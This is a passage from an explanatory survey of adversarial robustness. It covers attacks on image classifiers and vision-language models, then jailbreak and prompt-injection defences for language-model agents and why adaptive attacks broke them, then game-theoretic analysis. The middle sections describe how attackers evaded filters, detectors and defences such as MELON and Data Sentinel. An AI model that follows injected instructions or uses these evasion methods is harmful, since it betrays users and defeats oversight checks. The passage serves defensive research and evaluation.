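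| Rounding, compressing or rebuilding the picture | 2018 | over 60% | 0% | Used the identity in the backward pass, and averaging where needed |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged over the random choices |
| PixelDefend (cleans up the picture with a generative model) | 2018 | 46% | 9% | Approximated the cleaning step in the backward pass |
| *k*-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 random points near the picture |
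| Error-correcting codes across several networks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% | Removed a calculation that spoiled the gradient |
| A diverse group of networks | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% | Ran the attack properly, then added a different one |
| Mixing the picture with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% | Included the mixing in the attack |

Breaking the defence that used a diverse group of networks took hardly any ingenuity. Its creators had tested it with several attacks, but these were nearly identical and took only ten steps each. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

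The Odds are Odd, a defence that took more thought to break, adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the network's scores change. This can expose standard attacks because they tend to produce pictures that the network either only just misclassifies or misclassifies with abnormal confidence. The Odds are Odd claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked picture until its scores matched that photograph's. When they also allowed for the noise, the defence caught none of the altered pictures, though it still flagged some ordinary ones by mistake.

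The creators of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply. The thirteen aren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to cover a variety of ideas, though they say that the results didn't affect which ones they published. To estimate how often published claims were wrong, we need a test that we can run on many models.

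### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The test combines four attacks and has no settings for users to choose, so they can't weaken it by choosing badly.

Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and go back to the best picture so far. A test like this would probably have exposed the weakness of the diverse group of networks immediately.

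One version uses the standard loss, and the other uses a new one. In its simplest form, the new loss uses the right class's lead over the next class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If a defence makes all the scores 100 times larger, the ratio is 200/400, which is still 0.5. Carlini and Wagner had undone defensive distillation by dividing the scores by its temperature, but with this loss an attacker doesn't need to notice that the scores are inflated.

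The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard test, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models, but the difference was more than ten percentage points for only 13, about a quarter of them. This is a milder result than thirteen out of thirteen defences failing, though an attack adapted to a specific defence could reduce its accuracy further.

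Croce and Hein make the same point and recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. AI agents have since made some progress in automating them. Once its four attacks are widely known, AutoAttack also becomes a fixed test that a new defence could pass, deliberately or by accident, without being robust.

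RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack and covers more than 120 models, deals with this problem by accepting results from adaptive attacks, so as to report the best known figure for each model. It also generally excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop when classifying a picture, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness.

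### Why adversarial training survived

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 didn't hide the gradient, and their accuracy held up. One was adversarial training and the other was a variant of it. Adversarial training means attacking the network while it is still learning and teaching it to classify the altered pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*,

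where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers and E for the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each picture that the attacker can find. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of pictures, adjusts the network to do better on the results, and goes on to the next batch. By then the network has changed, so the trainer has to run the attack again.

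A small loss at the exact inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those pictures, but PGD only approximates that maximum. To see how good the approximation was, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were all close together. The researchers concluded that other attacks that rely on the gradient would be unlikely to find much higher losses, so a network trained against PGD should resist them too.

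This was a conjecture based on experiments, and it has held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under their strongest white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure and listed it as 47%.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at *ε* = 8, the network learned to recognise only the narrow set of changes that this single step produces, and PGD still defeated it. A defence that hides gradients can cause the same problem by weakening the training attack. This happened with thermometer encoding, which had a claimed accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training but fell to 30% under a better attack, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. It also happened with *k*-winners-take-all, which deliberately makes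 the network's output discontinuous and did even worse.

Adversarial training took Mądry and colleagues roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because they used seven PGD steps for every CIFAR-10 picture, each about as much work as an ordinary training step. They also needed a larger network, because a small one trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave the same answer for every picture.

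Honest users pay a price as well. The same large network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Suppose that attackers alter a share *q* of all pictures and that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. Adversarial training then gives more correct answers overall only if

0.458*q* + 0.873(1 − *q*) > 0.952(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 15%. Few services face that many attacks. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. A photo album would probably be better off with ordinary training, while a system that checks identities might not be.

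The protection also covers only the kind of change that the network trained on. A network trained against small changes to every colour value may still be easily fooled by large changes to a few of them. Certified defences, which can prove that no change below a certain size will succeed, are limited in a similar way.

Accuracy under attack has improved since 2017, mainly through larger networks and more training pictures. RobustBench lists a 2019 model at 59.5% on CIFAR-10 at *ε* = 8. In May 2026 CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed a 2021 model at 66.1% and a 2023 model at 71.1%. The page had only three entries, so the real record may be higher. The 45.8% from 2017 came from a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the improvement is a little larger than these figures suggest. At 71.1%, an attacker can still make the classifier wrong on 29 of every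 100 pictures, even though they are thumbnails and there are only ten classes.

### The same attack on vision-language models

Many chatbots can now answer questions about pictures. These vision-language models are far larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier, and people act on their answers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked several leading models with ordinary PGD.

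They could not see inside the commercial models, so they relied on transfer. They computed gradients on a group of public CLIP models, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors that are close together when their meanings are similar. They then used PGD, usually with *ε* = 8, to alter each picture until its vector resembled that of another picture or phrase. The idea of attacking a group of public models to fool a private one dates from 2016.

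In one experiment, researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the first moon landing, and altered each to move it towards the phrase "fake news". They then asked each of six models five times whether each picture was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview every time. In another experiment, they altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble one another. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the attackers' chosen person in only 22% to 54%, so making a face unrecognisable is evidently easier than turning it into a particular other face.

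Some of the possible mistakes are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects so that models would mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Five models described it in every trial as safe to take during pregnancy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The attack needed *ε* = 32, a change that is easier for people to notice, because with smaller changes the models could still read the name on the box.

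Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help against this attack, because the model isn't doing anything it should refuse, only misidentifying what is in the picture. Pictures that carry a jailbreak transfer poorly between models. This attack may transfer so well because it targets how models recognise what is in a picture, and Zhang and colleagues think that different models share the basic features they use to do this.

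These experiments show what an attacker could do, not that criminals are doing it. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, and some of the changes were visible at high resolution. At *ε* = 4, attempts to pass one public figure off as another almost never worked. Criminals have mostly ignored gradient attacks on images because cruder tricks were enough. But crude tricks don't work on someone who can see the picture and trusts the chatbot's description of it, so attackers have a new reason to make their changes hard to see.

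When the researchers showed models the original and altered versions of a picture and asked which one someone had manipulated, the models chose correctly. This looks encouraging for defenders, but the researchers had only limited the size of the noise and had not otherwise tried to hide it. The detectors of 2017 also worked well until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade them.

Adversarial training is hard to apply here because it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of change used in training. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the weakness to disappear soon. On 3 February 2026 they reported it to xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions about pictures on the social network X. They offered to wait two months before publishing but got no reply.

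An attacker can test several versions of a picture in private, through a developer's paid interface or a second account, and post only the one that works. If a defence had a 95% chance of stopping each version, independently of the others, an attacker who made 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

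## Do defences for language models fail in the same way?

Most published defences for language models have failed because their developers tested them against existing attacks, and somebody then designed new ones. Defences for image classifiers often failed for the same reason, but many of them worked by disrupting the gradients that attacks relied on. Many language-model defences instead trained a model, or a filter around it, to resist attacks that the developers had already seen.

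The main evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original tests had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had already broken many of the image defences. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

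### How text changes the attacker's task

An attacker who alters a picture has a clear limit on the change, *ε*, can follow the gradient, and sees at once whether the classifier got the picture wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that little of this carries over to language models. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of *ε*, because any text that produces a forbidden answer counts.

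Gradients also help attackers less with text than with images. An attacker can raise a colour value from 100 to 102 but can't change a word by a tiny amount, so a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, is a poor guide to swapping one word for another. The suffix method of Zou and colleagues compensates by trying 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of 20 tokens.

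Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared this gradient method with one in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own attempts. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the rewriting method 45.2%.

Success is also harder to measure. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers usually use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence using the same model to block answers will get a perfect score, because it removes exactly the answers that would have counted against it. Prompt injection is easier to score, since researchers can check whether the agent sent the attacker's email.

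### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe their four types of attack as versions of the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next candidates.

The gradient version is the method of Zou and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used theirs against only one defence.

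In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times in a session. After many sessions, training makes the attacking model more likely to use approaches that scored well.

The search version keeps a pool of past attempts and leaves the attacking model unchanged. One model rewrites attempts from the pool, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and promising ones go back into the pool. The rating matters because a pass or fail result would not show which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Each search could make up to 800 attempts.

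In the fourth version, people did the proposing and selecting themselves, in a contest with more than 500 participants.

Automatic scores can mislead an attacker as well as a defender. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing any real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Why the twelve defences failed

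Eight of the defences are meant to protect agents against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as managing email and booking travel while reading material that contains planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
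| Spotlighting | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% to 23%, depending on the model | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

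The filtering figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it, so even a static test on that model would have given reason to doubt the defence.

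Prompting defences add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted text and tells the model to give it more attention, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Both are designed for injections that draw the model away from its task. Many successful attacks instead presented the planted task as something the user's request required, so pointing the model back to the request didn't help. RPO tries to stop jailbreaks with a prompt that was automatically optimised against earlier attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it 98% of the time.

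Defences based on training teach a model to resist attacks by showing it examples. MetaSecAlign and StruQ do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Attacks on these defences often imitated the developer's system messages. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure to that of image classifiers trained on weak or fixed attacks instead of fresh ones. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against an attacking model that kept improving, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) still describes robustness as far from solved.

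Filtering defences use a safety classifier to check the model's inputs or outputs. The successful attacks often looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop many real ones. The filters were already too strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI Detector. PIGuard's better result may therefore come partly from blocking so much.

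Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, show how an attacker can fool an agent and its filter at once. They look for a text that minimises

*αL*attack + (1 − *α*)*L*detect.

The first loss is low when the agent is likely to use the tool the attacker wants, and the second is low when the filter is likely to pass the text as harmless. The weight *α* sets the balance between them. One filter caught 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of the new ones against one agent and 10% against another. Carlini and Wagner fooled image detectors in much the same way in 2017.

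Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. Training on attacks had reduced the success rate against one agent from 56% to 12%, but the adaptive attack raised it above 50% again. Another defence paraphrased outside text to break up strings that an attacker had optimised. Zhan and colleagues beat it by optimising a text that the paraphraser would turn into a working attack.

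The last group of defences relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside material, and flags the material as dangerous if the model fails to do so. The reinforcement-learning attack redefined the task, which changed what the protected model did without triggering the check.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the outside material probably caused it. An attacker can defeat this with instructions that take effect only during the real task. The search found such attacks 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence can rely on a secret key, but MELON's harmless request was a poor key because the attacker didn't need its exact wording.

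### Adding more layers

Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence separately and suggest that a combination might be stronger. If three filters each missed 20% of attacks, and their misses were independent, only 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. But if all three missed the same attacks, 20% would still get through.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the second problem in their own defence. The defence protects a system that looks up documents before answering a question, because an attacker might plant false documents. One layer screens new documents, another ranks the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and a third compares answers from three different language models. Together, the layers reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 79% to 1%.

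Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the false documents. All 500 they tested passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. The other two layers could not make up for the first layer's failure because they relied on the same documents. Three models given the same false information will often produce the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

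### People against automated search

Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting instructions for AgentDojo agents. They could watch each agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they didn't know whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

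On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the search solved 69% and the participants collectively solved all of them. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as solved if any participant succeeded, while the search ran only once. If 50 people independently tried a scenario and each had a 10% chance of solving it, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two solved fewer than the search.

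The contest is less useful for measuring how much each defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is a filter that only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made attacks easier. The people who tried the defended version were probably more skilled or had learned from earlier attempts.

### Does the attacker learn, or only try more often?

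An attacker with 15 attempts should do better than one with a single attempt, even without learning anything. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of having more attempts from the effect of learning from them. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started each round afresh.

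| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues had given slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

These figures alone don't prove that learning from failure helps, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, not far below the result for Gemini. Learning did help in a separate test on three scenarios. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers that couldn't see them succeeded in none of 36. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more successful attacks.

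The models behind this average differed widely. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a password it was supposed to protect in 30 of 60 trials, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 trials, and Opus never did. A developer who looks only at the average could miss a weakness that an attacker would find quickly.

### How much the attackers were given

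Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback. For attacks on filters, they gave the search program the filter's confidence that a text was dangerous. Zhan and colleagues assumed white-box access and tested only two small models. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't see whether a stranger's assistant followed it, but they may be able to practise on the same assistant through their own account.

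Practising attacks on a different model is less useful. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on the others. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. When their rewriting method could query GPT-5 directly and had four independent attempts, it succeeded on about 30% of tasks.

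Static tests are therefore still useful for estimating how well a defence will work against people who copy known attacks. Most of the prompt injections that Google found on the web were crude, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks from 30% to zero, though PromptGuard cut it only to 26%.

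We also can't rank the twelve defences by attack success rate, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test where they could. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase, while for MetaSecAlign it had to make an agent carry out an unwanted task.

To see what a defence adds, we have to compare defended and undefended models under the same adaptive attack. The search succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, typically after 13 attempts. With PIGuard, it succeeded in 71% of scenarios, typically after 46 attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini, the success rate was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. This suggests that prompting defences like Spotlighting can add some robustness, although Nasr and colleagues say they add none. The difference may be partly chance, because they ran the search only once per scenario and results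 vary a lot between runs.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive tests on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

Attack success rates against MetaSecAlign also differ between studies. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, but He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, adapted the same search method and succeeded only 25% of the time. They allowed 200 attempts instead of 800, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the original search typically needed only 37. Their search beat MELON 82% of the time, so it was not weak in general. The two teams used different samples of AgentDojo tasks, which may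 explain part of the gap. Attacks designed by AI agents in the Claudini experiments also broke MetaSecAlign, so an attacker can probably succeed more than 25% of the time.

### Better models and better attackers

Leading models have become much harder to attack since these tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, injections from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant the problem of prompt injection was solved.

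The researchers built an attacker from 16 AI agents, working in eight pairs. The agents shared notes, could see the most successful attempts so far, and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The planted tasks were unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. They were also harmless, so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising a dangerous action. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

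| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attackers would have found no successful attacks. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. Letting Argon add its successful attacks to a shared library and reuse them raised its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts from 65% to 95%.

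These rates may overstate the danger to users because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models. Also, a model that records an unwanted blood-pressure reading might still refuse to send someone's savings to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful action. With the safeguards on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

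### Defences that have held up so far

A defence can survive an adaptive test because the attack gets no feedback to improve on. In the tests for *RAISED* (2026), a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, an adaptive attack program scored zero on every attempt against most of the defended models, so it could not rank its attempts. Image attacks have the same problem when a defence makes the gradient zero. The *RAISED* researchers rightly did not count the program's failures as evidence that their defence was robust.

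He and colleagues have better evidence for their own defence, AttriGuard. Whenever an agent proposes an action, AttriGuard runs the agent again on a version of the outside material with the commands toned down. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the material probably prompted it, so AttriGuard blocks the action. Static attacks never succeeded in their tests. The adaptive search used knowledge of how AttriGuard works to try to manipulate it directly, but succeeded in only 4 of 61 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3. Raising the limit on Gemini from 200 to 500 attempts produced no further successes.

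All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. A mild hint that the site had more information was enough, because visiting it looked like a natural part of the user's task. AttriGuard isn't designed to stop attacks that only change what an agent writes, such as a biased review. He and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack on it, as did the creators of many image defences that others later broke. The same caution applies to *WARD* (2026), a safety classifier for web agents. Its developers trained it against adapting attacks and report that it catches nearly all attacks aimed at it.

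Even a simple prompt can protect a model against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios involving forged authority, they fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none, though the true rate in each could still be as high as about 8%. The added paragraph did nothing to protect the password.

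Defences seem to work better when ordinary program code makes the final decision. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A program that checked each answer before the user saw it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But this only works when the programmer can specify what to look for, which is much easier for a password than for dangerous advice.

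Other defences use fixed rules to limit what an agent may do. Nasr and colleagues did not test some of these defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have tested most rule-based defences mainly against static attacks.

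Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks every action against a set of permissions. It reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically for Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They did not develop Progent, so they had less reason to test it leniently. But they used a single hand-written attack on a small model, and they say that a stronger, automatically optimised attack has yet to be tried.

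## Why does the side that moves second usually have the advantage?

In most of the tests that broke defences for image and language models, the attackers started after the defenders had finished. A small game shows how much this order can matter.

### Two attacks and two defences

Suppose an email provider can check either the text of each message or the pictures in it, but not both. A spammer can put an advertisement in either place.

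| | Filter checks text | Filter checks pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the text | Filter blocks it | Gets through |
| Spam in a picture | Gets through | Filter blocks it |

Even when both sides' tools stay the same, the amount of spam that gets through depends on who can see the other's choice. If the provider chooses first and the spammer finds out the choice, all the spam gets through. If the spammer chooses first and the provider can respond, the filter blocks all of it. If neither can see the other's choice, each does best to choose by tossing a coin, and half of the spam gets through.

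More generally, let *u*(*a*, *d*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against defence *d*. Then

max over *a* of min over *d* of *u*(*a*, *d*) ≤ min over *d* of max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *d*).

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply, while on the right the defender commits first. In the spam game the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. To see why the inequality always holds, let *a*₁ be the attacker's best opening choice and *d*₁ the defender's. The left side is at most *u*(*a*₁, *d*₁), which is at most the right side. So if one side's gain is always the other's loss, moving second never hurts. But it doesn't help if a single defence is best against every attack, as it would be if the provider could check both text and pictures.

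John von Neumann proved in 1928 that moving second gives no advantage in finite games of this kind if both players may randomise and the second sees only the first's probabilities, not the actual choice. Randomising helps the defender in the spam game because no message there works against both filters. But suppose the spammer finds a third kind of message that gets past either filter 80% of the time. The spammer can then succeed 80% of the time however the coin lands. The attackers who averaged over the random choices of image defences found attacks of this sort.

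Moving first can be an advantage when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose that putting up with a spammer costs the provider 3 and suing costs 4, while the spammer gains 5 if the provider doesn't sue and loses 2 if it does. Once the spam has arrived, suing costs the provider more than putting up with it, and a spammer who knows this will go ahead. If the provider can commit in advance to suing, the spammer stays away and the provider loses nothing. This works only on attackers who believe the threat and care about the loss.

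### Taking turns with a spammer

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter taking turns, using 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. The spammer then added innocent words to its messages, gaining 20 points for each message that got through and losing 1 for each word added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The same filter then missed all 481 spam messages.

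The filter then adapted by also calculating how likely it was that a spammer had made each message by disguising another one. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops once the message passes, so a message that barely passes because of a few very innocent words is suspicious. The adapted filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, while the original had blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam messages before it adapted and 164 afterwards.

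In each case the side that had just moved did much better. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the version with added words for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The words the spammer added came to count as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again.

The filter recovered so well partly because it used exact information about how the spammer chose words and the penalty for each change. Lowd and Meek's objection to assuming perfect knowledge applies to filters as well as to spammers. If the spammer had used a different trick, the new filter might have done no better than the old one.

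A defender who has to go first can at least plan for the reply. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, trained spam filters in this way. In a Stackelberg game a leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and responds. If *w* stands for the filter's settings and *R*(*w*) for the spammer's best replies to them, the designer looks for

min over *w* of max over *r* in *R*(*w*) of cost(*w*, *r*).

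This is less pessimistic than preparing for the worst possible message, because *R*(*w*) contains only replies that are in the spammer's interest. A message so garbled that nobody would buy anything might get past the filter, but no sensible spammer would send it. In the model, a spammer adds or deletes about 32 words per message when the penalty for changes is small, and fewer than two when it is very large.

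Brückner and Scheffer also considered filters designed on the assumption that both sides move at once. Such a design is safe only if the spammer knows nothing about the filter and the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. A designer who plans as the leader, moving first, needs neither condition, but assumes that the spammer responds rationally and that what the spammer is trying to minimise can be written down.

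They trained each filter on 400 old emails and tested it on later mail from four collections. Their best leader filter did significantly better than an ordinary one in 69 of 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter that planned for simultaneous moves, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14. Planning ahead made hardly any difference on a collection that covered only about three months, when spammers had little time to change. These results are a good reason to expect spammers to react, but they are weak evidence about the disadvantage of moving first, because the spammers had written the test messages in response to other filters.

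### Trying again

Attackers often need to succeed only once. If each try has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 100 tries, 50% after 693 and 99% after 5,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 5,000 tries, the defence could let through only about one attempt in 500,000.

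The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A filter that always treats the same message the same way will block all 5,000 identical copies if it blocks the first. An average of 0.1% could also mean that one attacker in 1,000 has a technique that always works and the others have no chance. The formula underestimates attackers who learn from their failures, because *p* rises as they continue. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks, which lowers *p*.

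### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related, although detection seems easier because a detector can reject a suspicious picture without working out what it shows. Carlini and Wagner found that many of the detectors they tested failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector they faced.

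A detector is robust on a picture *x* at distance *ε* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every altered version within *ε*, either gives the right class or rejects the picture. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2. Suppose an attacker alters *x* by up to *ε*/2, producing *x̂*. The classifier runs the detector on *x̂* and uses the class if it gets one. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches the pictures within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and uses the class the detector gives it.

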